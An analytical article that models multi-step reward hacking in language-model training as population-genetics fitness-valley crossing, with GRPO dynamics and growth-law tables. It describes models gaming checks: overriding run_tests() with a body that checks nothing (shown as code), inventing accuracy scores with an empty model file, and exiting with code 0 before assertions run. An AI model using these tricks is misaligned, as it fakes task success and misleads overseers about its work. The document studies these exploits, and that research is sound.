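# Multi-step reward exploits in language-model training, analysed as the crossing of fitness valleys

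## Exploits that pay only when complete, and why their onset can look sudden

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Many examples come from models learning to program, which hard-code the answers to visible test cases or tamper with the tests. Some exploits take a single action. Others require two or more, and an attempt that leaves one out earns no more than honest work, and sometimes less.

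A similar problem arises in biology when a population acquires a trait that needs several mutations, each useless or harmful without the others. Population geneticists call the stretch of less fit intermediates a fitness valley, and they have a worked theory of how long populations take to cross one. Typically, there is a long wait before the trait spreads rapidly. Training runs can look similar, with an exploit staying rare for a long time and then filling most of the model's output within a few dozen updates. It is an open question whether the two processes have more in common than the shape of this curve.

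Exploits with several parts have been observed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The submission checker required a report file with three numerical scores and checked that a model file existed. The model read the checker's code, invented plausible scores and saved an empty model file. Either file alone would have failed the check. Because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already been trained, the episode doesn't show how training combines such parts. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that several sources report exploits with increasingly numerous and complex steps.

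### Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards

In this kind of training, a program decides the reward, such as a mathematics checker that compares the final answer or a test suite that runs the code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such signals look objective but are narrow, because they reward a checkable outcome regardless of how the model reached it.

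In each training step, the model receives a prompt and produces a group of complete outputs for it, called rollouts. The checker gives each rollout a reward, and an update then makes higher-reward rollouts more probable and lower-reward ones less probable. The steps of an exploit, by contrast, are actions or choices of wording within a rollout.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm in most of the coding experiments that bear on the question, measures "better" against the rest of the group. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it out, rollout i with reward r_i gets the advantage

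A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the model's parameters θ move by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | prompt)

where G is the size of the group, η the learning rate and π(y_i | prompt) the probability that the model gives to rollout y_i. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator and put limits on the size of the update.)

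If one rollout in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 through an exploit and the others earn 0, the exploit's advantage is about 3.9 and each other rollout's is about −0.26. If three honest solutions also earn 1, the exploit's advantage falls to about 1.7. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on prompts where honest solutions are rare.

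GRPO also applies the advantage to the whole rollout. It cannot identify which line of code earned the reward, so it makes everything in a winning rollout more probable and everything in a losing one less probable. A rollout with half of an exploit and incorrect code gets the same small penalty as any other failure in its group.

### The overwrite exploit

The blog post *Steering RL Training* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on LeetCode programming problems with one loophole left open. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) later recorded 305 training runs with a loophole of the same kind. According to the prompt, the model's solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but the prompt does not include that function, and the model can write its own. In Python, a later definition of a name replaces an earlier one, so if the harness (the program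 that runs the tests and assigns the reward) loads its own tests before the model's code, the model's function runs instead.

The exploit has two steps. Step A is to define run_tests(). Step B is to write its body so that any code passes.

```python
class Solution:
    def solve(self, nums):
        return 0        # wrong for almost every input

def run_tests():        # step A: take over the name the harness calls
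    pass                # step B: check nothing, so nothing can fail
```

Qwen wrote various bodies for the function during training. Some printed the test values instead of comparing them, and some used a custom assertEqual that never raised an error.

Two steps give four combinations. Let h be the honest solve rate, the probability that a rollout without the exploit passes legitimately. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

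| Steps present | What the model writes | Average reward, plateau case | Average reward, valley case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A solution | h | h |
| A only | A solution, and a run_tests() with genuine tests | h | h − c |
| B only | A solution, and an empty checker under a name the harness never calls | h | h |
| A and B | Any code, and a run_tests() that checks nothing | 1 | 1 |

The middle two rows are partial exploits. They carry no penalty in the plateau case, but in the valley case a rollout with step A alone loses c in reward. The harness's reward rule determines which column applies, and small differences in the rule matter a good deal.

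Deng and colleagues give half a point for code that compiles and three points for code that passes either the real tests or the model's own run_tests(). Step A therefore cannot lower the reward directly, because a model that writes faulty tests still gets the three points if its solution passes the real ones. The environment has no valley, apart from incidental losses such as those from running into the length limit.

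A valley needs a harsher harness, one in which the model's function replaces the real tests outright. Now a model that writes tests in good faith has to work out the expected answers itself. Suppose a fraction e of its test functions wrongly reject correct code, and a fraction w wrongly accept incorrect code because the tests are thin. Step A alone then earns

h(1 − e) + (1 − h)w

on average, so that c = he − (1 − h)w. With h = 0.2 and e = 0.25 the false rejections cost 0.05. But there are four times as many wrong solutions as right ones to slip through, and once w passes 1/16 the valley has closed and step A pays by itself. On harder problems it closes sooner: at h = 0.05, a w of about 1.3% is enough.

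The same arithmetic suggests that the plateau in the recorded overwrite runs was not perfectly flat. Under the either-or rule, step A alone earns h + (1 − h)w, which exceeds h whenever the model's tests are laxer than the real ones. *Steering RL Training* lists functions that checked only the elementary examples from the problem statement, which lets some wrong code pass. Where such weak checks are common, reward rises gently on the way to the full exploit, so training has no plateau or valley to cross.

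The number of steps also depends on the harness. In a second example, the model edits the test file (step A) and inserts a call that ends the program with exit code 0, the code for success, before the first assertion runs (step B). A harness that checks only the exit code records a pass. Without the exit call, the assertions still run, and an exit call in a file that never runs has no effect. If the test file imports the model's own code, however, an exit call at the top of that code may be enough, making this a one-step exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) lists the exit call as an exploit surface in its own right.

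### The terms from population genetics

In biology, a type's fitness is its expected number of offspring. The counterpart here is the average reward of rollouts with a given combination of steps. Rad and colleagues give this parallel a mathematical basis. They take a behaviour's expected advantage as its fitness and derive from GRPO an equation of the replicator family, in which types gain share when their fitness is above average and lose it when below. Normalising rewards within a group changes their scale but not their order, so the raw averages in the table are enough to distinguish a valley from a plateau.

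A mutation is a change during copying that turns one type into another. The closest equivalent in training is a rollout that happens to contain a step the model rarely takes. This parallel is looser, because an organism with two mutations usually descends from one with a single mutation, whereas every rollout is a fresh sample, so both steps can appear together before training has changed anything.

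Epistasis means that the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. Writing R for the average rewards in the table, its size is

R(A and B) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither)

which comes to 1 − h on the plateau and 1 − h + c in the valley. If the steps contributed independently it would be zero. The valley case also has sign epistasis: step A lowers the average reward by c when B is absent and raises it by 1 − h when B is present. On the plateau the effect of A goes from nothing to 1 − h, which is epistasis without a change of sign.

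A fitness valley is a route to a fitter type whose intermediates are less fit than the starting point, and a fitness plateau is one whose intermediates are equally fit. In the right-hand column of the table, fitness dips along the route through A but stays level along the route that starts with B. A model probably seldom takes the level route, since little would lead it to write an empty checker that nothing calls, whereas the prompt mentions run_tests().

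### Latent period and onset

The latent period is the training time during which an exploit stays rare. Onset is the training step at which the exploit rate first passes a stated threshold, but studies don't agree on the threshold. Deng and colleagues use half of all rollouts. Beigi and colleagues use a quarter, at two evaluations in a row. *Steering RL Training* counts a run as hacked once exploits outnumber correct solutions, so its threshold is not a fixed percentage and is reached sooner when the model is bad at the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires both a gap between the exploitable reward and a clean one and a certain prevalence of the shortcut among high-scoring outputs. Someone who wanted early warning might well choose 2%. If the exploit rate climbs from near zero to 50% in 20 training steps, choosing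 2% instead of 50% can move the onset by most of those 20 steps, so onset times from different studies are not directly comparable.

The studies also differ in what they count as an exploit. *Steering RL Training* counts rollouts whose code fails the real tests but passes its own. Deng and colleagues include attempts, and they label a run_tests() harmful if, among other things, it rejects a correct reference solution. Such a rollout may contain step A, fail at step B and earn no reward for passing, yet still count towards the exploit rate. This labelling is sensible for most purposes, but it makes valleys harder to study because the published curve combines partial and complete exploits.

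### Interaction or mere rarity

Let p be the probability that a rollout contains step A, and q the probability that it contains step B given A. The probability of the complete exploit is x = pq, and x0 is its value before training. If p and q both start at 2%, x0 is 0.04%, or one rollout in 2,500. At 256 rollouts per training step, the number *Steering RL Training* used, a complete exploit turns up about once every ten training steps. Qwen's actual starting rate for exploits and attempts together was 0.09%, or about one every four training steps.

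An exploit with several steps will tend to be rare at first because small probabilities multiply. But a one-step exploit with the same x0 would be just as rare, so a low starting probability is the main rival explanation for a sudden onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) planted a one-step exploit, a hidden bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The word's frequency stayed near zero for a long time, then rose to about half of rollouts in roughly 20 training steps. A keyword bonus has no partial version that lowers reward, so there was no valley to cross. Since the onset was sudden even without a valley, a sudden onset alone is not evidence that an exploit's steps interact.

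Interaction between the steps has to explain something beyond the effect of the starting rate. In a valley, training should make step A less likely before the model has found the complete exploit, so that x falls below x0 and the wait grows longer than the starting rate would suggest. When a complete exploit does earn reward, the update raises both p and q, which might make their product climb faster than the rate of a one-step exploit starting from the same x0. Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate does not determine onset, but this is not evidence of a valley, because their reward rule does not allow one. They also moved the onset by changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of rollouts while keeping the initial model the same.

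No published model appears to apply valley crossing to reward hacking in language models. Rad and colleagues come closest. They model behaviours competing for probability under GRPO, but each behaviour is complete from the start, so their equations don't represent partial exploits, and a behaviour that starts at probability zero stays there. Population geneticists have modelled intermediates and calculated crossing times, but for organisms that inherit their mutations. Applying valley crossing to a trained model would mean combining the two approaches, which has not been tested in either literature.

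## How populations cross fitness valleys

The simplest fitness valley is two mutations wide. The population starts with only one type, the wild type. Only double mutants, which carry both mutations, leave more offspring than the wild type. Population geneticists want to know how long double mutants take to appear and spread, and how that time depends on population size, mutation rates and the depth of the valley.

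*Fitness-valley crossing in subdivided asexual populations* (McLaren, 2016) traces the problem to Gillespie, who analysed strongly harmful intermediates in 1984, and to Kimura, who in 1985 studied pairs of mutations in which the second only repairs the damage of the first. Much of the later work came from cancer research, because some tumours start only after a cell has lost both copies of a protective gene. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) then combined the separate cases into one theory for asexual populations, where each individual is a copy of a single parent apart from new mutations.

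### The model and the two routes

The population has a constant size N. The wild type has fitness 1, the single mutant 1 − d and the double mutant 1 + s. In each generation, a wild-type individual mutates into a single mutant at rate μ0, and a single mutant mutates into a double mutant at rate μ1. The fitness landscape has a valley if d is above zero and a plateau if d is zero. The benefit s is well above 1/N but well below 1. Mutations never reverse, and they occur in a fixed order.

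Selection doesn't favour the single mutants, so they can only become common through genetic drift, the random change in frequencies that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a small population, drift sometimes carries the single mutants to 100%, which geneticists call fixation. The second mutation then arises in a population made up entirely of single mutants, a route called sequential fixation.

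In a large population such a takeover is very unlikely. Large populations usually cross by stochastic tunneling, in which the single mutants stay rare but one of their lineages acquires the second mutation before it dies out. *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* (Komarova, Sengupta and Nowak, 2003) describes a population of cells that is nearly always uniform and occasionally tunnels from one uniform state to another. *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004) studies the same situation with cells of types 0, 1 and 2, where a tunnel leads from all type 0 to all type 2 without the population ever being all type 1. The word is sometimes used more narrowly, as in *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, where tunneling means that both mutations arise in a single generation. This is the least likely way across in the model of Weissman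 and colleagues.

### The chance that a single mutant succeeds

Even a double mutant usually dies out, because it begins as one individual, which can easily leave no offspring whatever its fitness. Its descendants survive while they are few with a probability of about s, so when s = 0.1, roughly nine in ten new double mutants leave no lasting descendants. Once the descendants number around 1/s, chance matters little and they grow steadily. Weissman and colleagues call this establishment, and they call a single mutant successful if its descendants include a double mutant that establishes. The central quantity in the theory is p1, the probability that a single mutant is successful.

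When the intermediates are neutral, births and deaths balance, so the average size of a lineage that starts from a single mutant stays at one. But most lineages die out within a few generations, and only about 1 in T lasts T generations. For the average to stay at one, the lineages that last that long must have grown to around T individuals.

A lineage with about T members for about T generations adds up to T² individual-generations, which Weissman and colleagues call its weight. Each of these is an opportunity for the second mutation, at rate μ1, and each double mutant that results has a probability s of establishing. The expected number of established double mutants is therefore about μ1·s·T², which reaches one when T is 1/√(μ1·s). A lineage lasts that long with probability √(μ1·s), so

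p1 ≈ √(μ1·s)

Most valley crossings come from the rare lineages that grow very large. The chance that a lineage lasts T generations falls as 1/T, but its number of opportunities to gain the next mutation rises as T².

If the single mutants are harmful, selection limits how large a lineage can grow. While it has far fewer than 1/d members, drift outweighs selection and the lineage behaves as though it were neutral. It almost never gets much bigger than that. About a fraction d of lineages reach this size, and they have a weight of around 1/d², so

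p1 ≈ d · (μ1·s/d²) = μ1·s/d

Both results also come from a single equation. A single mutant may die, divide in two, or produce a double mutant, and its chance of success must equal the average of the chances after each of these events. For small d and μ1 this reduces to

p1² + d·p1 = μ1·s

The first term on the left dominates when d is small, which gives the square root, and the second dominates when d is large. The change occurs around d = 2√(μ1·s).

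This threshold makes the distinction between a valley and a plateau less sharp than the definitions suggest. It is d = 0.0063 when μ1 = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.1. In a population of 100,000, a fitness disadvantage of 0.001 counts as strong selection by the usual test, since N·d is 100, and the single mutants would almost never take over. Yet the disadvantage lowers p1 by only about 15%. Weissman and colleagues point out that an intermediate with a slight advantage, smaller than √(μ1·s), also gives the dynamics of a plateau, because it produces its double mutant before the advantage has had time to matter.

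The argument breaks down in populations too small to hold a lineage of 1/√(μ1·s) individuals. There, a neutral single mutant succeeds mainly by taking over first. Since every individual alive has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population, p1 is 1/N. A harmful mutant takes over with the smaller probability

ρ = (e^d − 1) / (e^(Nd) − 1)

which shrinks exponentially once N is larger than 1/d. Tunneling becomes the more likely route when p1, calculated as for a large population, exceeds ρ. With the values above, this happens at about 320 individuals for neutral intermediates and, because selection closes off sequential fixation sooner, at about 110 if d = 0.05.

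### How long the crossing takes

New single mutants appear at a rate of N·μ0 per generation and a fraction p1 of them succeed, so the average wait for the first successful one is

1 / (N·μ0·p1)

The single mutant's lineage then has to drift until it produces the double mutant, which takes about 0.7/√(μ1·s) generations if the intermediates are neutral and 1/d if they are clearly harmful. The double mutant takes another 0.6/s generations to establish. When N·μ0 is far below 1, both steps add little to the total waiting time.

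Suppose N = 100,000, μ0 = 10⁻⁶, μ1 = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.1. A new single mutant then appears about once every ten generations. With neutral intermediates, p1 is 1 in 316 and the wait is about 3,200 generations. The successful lineage drifts for about 220 generations, and establishment takes six. If the single mutant has a fitness disadvantage of d = 0.05, p1 falls to 1 in 5,000 and the wait rises to 50,000 generations.

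Both waits are short compared with the time one individual would take to acquire both mutations at once. That route produces one established double mutant per million generations, a rate found by multiplying N, μ0, μ1 and s. Intermediates shorten the wait because they persist. Even at d = 0.05, an average lineage of intermediates amounts to 20 individual-generations, so the wait is one-twentieth as long, or 50,000 generations.

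Population size affects the two cases differently. The waiting times below come from Weissman and colleagues' formulas, with the same mutation rates and s as before.

| Population size | Neutral intermediates | Intermediates with d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000,000 generations | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 320,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 50,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 125 | 500 |

Under sequential fixation with neutral intermediates, the wait is 1/μ0 at any population size, because a larger population produces more mutants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. With harmful intermediates, the wait first grows with population size, because selection becomes more effective at preventing them from taking over. It peaks at around 30 million generations in a population of about 150, then falls as tunneling replaces sequential fixation.

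The last row needs a different formula. At N = 10,000,000 ten new single mutants appear in every generation, and many potentially successful lineages drift at the same time. The simple formula would give a wait of 32 generations for neutral intermediates, which is shorter than the time a typical successful lineage needs to grow. Treating the number of single mutants as a smoothly rising quantity gives

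√(π / (2·N·μ0·μ1·s))

or about 125 generations. For the harmful case the formula doesn't change, since selection keeps the single mutants at a steady number of N·μ0/d. In still larger populations double mutants also arise all the time, and chance drops out of the process altogether.

Weissman and colleagues checked these results against simulations that tracked every individual, with 500 runs for each setting. The two agreed closely across population sizes, apart from errors of about 30% where N·μ0 is near 1, so there is little doubt about the mathematics, given the model. It is less clear how often living populations meet the model's assumptions, although McLaren cites genomic evidence that tunneling occurred repeatedly in mitochondrial genes for transfer RNA.

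The assumption that every individual competes equally with every other often fails, because real populations live in patches. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that splitting a population up speeds valley crossing substantially only if each patch, left to itself, would cross by sequential fixation. Suppose the 100,000 individuals of the example live in 2,000 patches of 50. With d = 0.05, the first patch crosses after about 3,000 generations, compared with 50,000 for the undivided population. The double mutants then have to migrate to the other patches, and McLaren found that in extremely subdivided populations this slow spread can cancel much of the time saved.

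### Valleys more than two mutations wide

The argument extends to any number of mutations K by working backwards. If three are needed, a double mutant is in the position that the single mutant had before. It succeeds with probability p2 = √(μ2·s) on a plateau, and a single mutant succeeds with probability √(μ1·p2). Continuing in this way, Weissman and colleagues obtain for nearly neutral intermediates

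p1 ≈ s^(1/2^(K−1)) · μ1^(1/2) · μ2^(1/4) · … · μ_(K−1)^(1/2^(K−1))

and for clearly harmful ones

p1 ≈ s · (μ1/d1) · (μ2/d2) · … · (μ_(K−1)/d_(K−1))

where d1, d2 and so on are the costs of carrying one mutation, two mutations and so on.

With N, μ0 and s as in the example, and 10⁻⁴ for every later mutation rate, the waits in generations are as follows.

| Mutations needed | Neutral intermediates | Every intermediate with d = 0.05 | All mutations in one individual at once |
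|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 18,000 | 25 million | 10 billion |
| 4 | 42,000 | 12.5 billion | 100 trillion |

On the plateau, requiring a third mutation with a rate of 1 in 10,000 multiplies the wait by less than six. When two mutations are needed, the successful single-mutant lineage typically reaches 316 individuals and lasts for 316 generations. This gives it a weight of 100,000, so it produces about ten double mutants, one of which establishes. When three are needed, each double mutant has only a 1 in 316 chance of success, so the single-mutant lineage has to produce about 316 of them. A lineage that reaches 1,800 individuals and lasts for 1,800 generations can do this. It is 5.6 times as large and therefore 5.6 times as rare. Doubling the size of a lineage quadruples its output because it also lasts twice as long, so the wait grows much more slowly than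 the product of the mutation rates would suggest.

In a valley, lineages can't grow larger to compensate for needing more mutations. A lineage with a fitness disadvantage of 0.05 has an average weight of 20 however many mutations remain, so it produces an average of 0.002 offspring with the next mutation. Each further mutation required multiplies the wait by 500.

Wide plateaus require large populations. The four-mutation figure depends on a lineage of 4,200 individuals being a small part of the whole population. Smaller populations combine drift and tunnelling. With three mutations and a few hundred to 1,800 individuals, the first mutation usually takes over by drift, and the population then tunnels through the second to the third.

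If the mutations can come in any order, there are K! possible paths, but the crossing isn't always K! times as fast. In a valley the rates of the separate paths add up, so three mutations in any order arrive six times as fast as in one fixed order. On a plateau they arrive only 4.2 times as fast, because the paths share their early intermediates. A lineage with more ways to succeed doesn't need to grow as large, but the size it needs falls only with the square root of the number of ways.

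*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) makes the same comparison for mutations so rare that each one takes over the population or dies out before the next arises. For five neutral mutations in a population of 100, with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ and a final fitness of 1.1, its formulas give a crossing time of about 410,000 generations if the mutations must occur in a fixed order and 140,000 if they can occur in any order. Allowing all 120 orders makes the crossing only about three times as fast, because the speed-up at each stage depends on the number of mutations still available, which falls from five to one.

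### Why the wait is close to exponential

As long as single mutants are rare, they appear independently and each has the same chance of success. The successful ones therefore arrive at random at a constant rate, N·μ0·p1, and the time until the first is exponentially distributed. A population that has gone 10,000 generations without crossing still has the same expected wait as it did at the start, because the earlier mutant lineages have died out.

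Durrett and Moseley (2015), in *Spatial Moran Models I. Stochastic Tunneling in the Neutral Case*, state when the waiting time for the first neutral double mutant is approximately exponential. In the notation used here, the wait divided by its mean, 1/(N·μ0·√μ1), tends to a standard exponential distribution if N is well above 1/√μ1 and well below 1/μ0. The lower limit ensures that the successful lineage is still a small part of the population when the second mutation arises. The upper limit ensures that the lineage's growth takes little time compared with the wait for it to appear.

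Exponentially distributed waiting times vary widely. With a mean of 3,200 generations, half of all populations cross within about 2,200 generations, but one in ten takes longer than 7,300. The spread of the double mutants after they are established is far more regular. Their ratio to the wild type grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, so with s = 0.1 they go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 90 generations. A plot of their frequency over the whole period shows a flat line with a sudden step at an unpredictable time.

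A single mutation with the same benefit as the pair would spread at the same speed, and if it arose at a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, it would also have the same average wait of 3,200 generations. But if every mutation rate fell tenfold, the wait would become 10 times as long for the single mutation, about 32 times as long for the pair on the plateau, and 100 times as long for the pair in a deep valley.

The exponential approximation also fails at very short times, when even a lucky lineage hasn't had time to grow. In the example, it predicts that 1.6% of populations cross within the first 50 generations, but the true figure is closer to 0.1%. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, analysed this early period because it matters for cancer, which occurs in people whose cells gather the mutations much faster than average. For a shallow valley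 of K mutations, the probability of having crossed by time t grows at first as t^K, then as t^(K−1), and so on down to t, before it levels off. Some researchers have tried to infer the number of mutations behind a cancer from how steeply its incidence rises with age. Weissman and colleagues consider this seriously problematic, because the steepness changes over time and also depends on mutation rates and fitness costs that nobody knows well.

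### Recombination

In a sexual population, a lineage doesn't have to acquire both mutations itself. If one parent carries mutation A and the other carries mutation B, recombination can combine them in their offspring. But when a double mutant mates with a wild type, recombination can also separate the mutations, leaving offspring with only one each.

Let r be the recombination rate between the two genes, and suppose that both mutations arise at rate μ and each reduces fitness by d. If r < s, a double mutant establishes with probability of about s − r. Recombination supplies double mutants at a rate proportional to r, so this route works best when r·(s − r) is greatest, at r = s/2. When r exceeds s, recombination breaks up double mutants faster than selection can multiply them.

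A little recombination shortens the wait for a crossing. The reduction is small when the intermediates are neutral, because asexual lineages can already drift to large sizes. Weissman and colleagues give a case with N = 100,000, μ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and s = 0.05, where the best recombination rate halves the wait. The reduction is larger when the intermediates are mildly harmful, because selection keeps lineages from growing that large and recombination can combine the mutations from two smaller ones. It can then reach a factor of about √(N·d). In simulations with N = 10⁸, μ = 2 × 10⁻⁹, d = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and s = 0.05, the wait at the best recombination rate was a twentieth of the asexual wait, but when the two genes recombined freely it was about 200 times the asexual wait.

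To see where this delay comes from, suppose that r is much larger than s. Recombination then shuffles the mutations so thoroughly that carrying A says nothing about whether an individual also carries B. Let x be the frequency of B. Adding A to an individual that has B raises its fitness from 1 − d to 1 + s, a gain of s + d. Adding A to one without B costs d. On average the effect of A is

x·(s + d) − (1 − x)·d = x·(s + 2d) − d

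which is positive only if x exceeds d/(s + 2d). The same goes for B and the frequency of A. While both mutations are rarer than this, selection removes both. Once both are more common, selection spreads both.

The population therefore has two stable states, one almost entirely wild type and one almost entirely double mutant. An infinitely large population would stay in the first for ever. A finite one can leave it only if drift happens to carry both frequencies up to the threshold against selection. When d is well below s, the threshold is close to d/s, and the relative probability of finding the population with frequencies x_A and x_B is roughly

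exp[−N·(d·(x_A + x_B) − s·x_A·x_B)]

At x_A = x_B = d/s, the expression in the outer round brackets equals 2d²/s − d²/s = d²/s. The population is in its starting state exp(N·d²/s) times as often as at the threshold, and the waiting time is of the same order.

For N = 100,000, d = 0.01 and s = 0.05, the exponent is 200. A more accurate version, N·d²/(s + 2d), gives about 143. The two exponents produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴, but either way the population will never cross. With a mutation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, an asexual population with the same N, d and s would need a few million generations to cross.

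Frequent recombination also reverses the effect of population size. Larger asexual populations beyond the tunneling threshold have a shorter wait, but with frequent recombination the wait increases with population size because its exponent is proportional to N. A population of 1,000 has an exponent of only about 2 and drifts over the threshold frequency fairly easily. Doubling the cost d roughly quadruples the exponent. If the intermediates are close to neutral, the threshold frequency is so low that drift and mutation reach it easily, and the wait is about as long as in the asexual case even with frequent recombination.

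### Competition with mutations that pay at once

So far, crossing the valley has been the population's only way to adapt. Usually, however, some single mutations bring an immediate benefit. The lineage argument gives reason to doubt that these always win. In a large population, a mutation with benefit s establishes with probability s, while the first mutation of a neutral pair with the same final benefit succeeds with probability √(μ1·s). In the running example these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.0032, a ratio of about 32. But there are far more possible pairs of mutations than single ones. If a population had 32 times as many first mutations leading to such pairs as beneficial single mutations, the two kinds of adaptation would arrive equally often. Weissman and colleagues stress that nobody knows the relative numbers of these mutations in nature.

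Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, studied populations that can evolve along either of two paths. The first is a single mutation, u, with an immediate benefit s_u. The second starts with a mutation, i, that lowers fitness by d but allows another mutation, v, with a larger total benefit s_v. Combining u with i or v is strongly harmful, so whichever path takes over the population excludes the other. They calculated the probability that v eventually takes over and compared the results with 1,000 simulated populations for each parameter setting.

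That probability first falls and then rises with population size. One example has s_u = 0.05, s_v = 0.07, d = 0.019, and mutation rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for u and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both i and v. In a population of 50, their formulas give the valley path a chance of about 36%, because drift is strong enough for the harmful intermediate to take over before u appears. In a population of 500, the chance is about 4%, because the intermediate can no longer take over and tunneling is too slow to beat u.

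In a population of a million, the valley path wins about 92% of the time. At this size, both u and i arise in every generation, so u has no head start. u takes a couple of hundred generations to spread, and meanwhile the remaining wild type keeps producing single mutants, some of which acquire v. Because v is fitter than u, it can overtake u even when u is already common.

For populations this large, the probability that v wins takes a simple form,

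1 − exp(−2·N·Γ)

where Γ = μ_i·μ_v·s_v·γ/s_u and the factor γ depends mainly on s_u and the cost of the intermediate. (Ochs and Desai use a model of reproduction with weaker drift, which accounts for the 2.) In the example the odds are even at a population of about 280,000. Since Γ contains the product of two mutation rates, the population size at which the valley path starts to win is roughly proportional to 1/μ². A valley with one more intermediate would win only in populations larger by a further factor of about 1/μ, and Ochs and Desai note that for more than a few intermediates the required size becomes unrealistic.

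## How policy-gradient training amplifies a rare one-step exploit

A one-step exploit has no valley to cross, but it can stay rare for most of a training run and then take over quickly, as the word "silver" did in Prime Intellect's experiment. The model already produces the exploit occasionally, and training takes time to amplify it. A late onset is therefore evidence of a valley only if it comes later than expected from amplification alone.

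Suppose only the exploit earns a reward. How fast its probability x grows depends on how the training algorithm turns advantages into changes in probability. Three growth laws cover the main cases, and they differ widely in how much a low starting value of x matters.

### Three growth laws

The replicator law carries over directly from biology, with probability in place of a type's frequency and advantage in place of fitness. If the exploit earns s and everything else earns 0, the average reward is s·x, the exploit's advantage over the average is s(1 − x), and

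dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

where t counts updates. While x is small, this is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Rad and colleagues show that training follows this law if each update maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Such an update multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage, much as a generation of selection multiplies a type's numbers by its fitness.

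Ordinary policy-gradient training changes probabilities less directly. It adjusts scores called logits, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. With one logit z for the exploit against everything else, x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of x with respect to z is x(1 − x). Following the gradient of the average reward therefore changes z at the rate s·x(1 − x). Converting the change in z back into a change in x brings in the same factor again, so

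dx/dt = s·x²(1 − x)²

Under this plain-gradient law, rarity slows the exploit's growth in two ways. The model seldom samples the exploit, so training seldom reinforces it. When training does raise the exploit's logit, its probability rises only slightly because it is already small. At x = 1%, the exploit grows at about a hundredth of the replicator rate.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes part of this handicap. For an all-or-nothing reward and a large group, the standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)). At x = 1% that is about 0.1, so the division makes a winning rollout's advantage ten times as large. Rad and colleagues put this into the softmax equation and obtain GRPO's average dynamics:

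dx/dt = η·[x(1 − x)]^(3/2)

Here η absorbs the learning rate and other constants. The equation was originally written for the shrinking probability of wrong answers, but it has the same form for whatever the checker rewards.

Integrating each law from x0 to one half gives the wait.

| Law | Time to reach one half | From x0 = 1% | From x0 = 0.01% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | (1/s)·ln((1 − x0)/x0) | 4.6/s | 9.2/s | 2 |
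| GRPO | (2/η)·(1 − 2x0)/√(x0(1 − x0)) | 19.7/η | 200/η | 10 |
| Plain gradient | (1/s)·[(1 − 2x0)/(x0(1 − x0)) + 2·ln((1 − x0)/x0)] | 108/s | 10,017/s | 93 |

Only the ratios, not the constants, can be compared between rows. Making an exploit a hundred times rarer doubles the wait under the replicator law and multiplies it by 93 under the plain-gradient law. If an exploit took 50 times as long to appear as one a hundred times more common, the delay would be far longer than expected under the replicator law but shorter than expected under the plain-gradient law.

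The two softmax laws also differ from biology in how they treat variants of the same exploit. Two wordings that earn the same reward keep the same ratio to each other under the replicator law, whereas under the softmax laws the more common one has a higher relative growth rate. Rad and colleagues find that, under the softmax laws, the wording with the highest initial probability eventually crowds out the rest. Pooling the wordings into a single starting rate, x0, is therefore misleading. If x0 is made up of ten equally common wordings, each with its own logit, and the alternatives to the exploit are very varied, the exploit as a whole starts growing at about a tenth of the speed of a single wording with the same total probability. The real slowdown should be smaller, because language models share parameters between similar outputs, so reinforcing one empty run_tests() presumably helps the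 others too.

### Why the curves look flat and then steep

In the following table each exploit starts at 0.1%, with the constants chosen so that all three reach one half at update 100.

| Law | Reaches 1% | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 33 | 68 | 100 | 132 |
| GRPO | 69 | 92 | 100 | 108 |
| Plain gradient | 89 | 99 | 100 | 101 |

A rise from 0.1% to 1% makes the exploit ten times as common but is invisible on a plot with a linear axis from 0 to 100%. Under the GRPO law, this rise takes up more than two-thirds of the wait. The rise from 10% to 90%, which an observer would call the takeover, lasts 17 updates under the GRPO law and fewer than three under the plain-gradient law.

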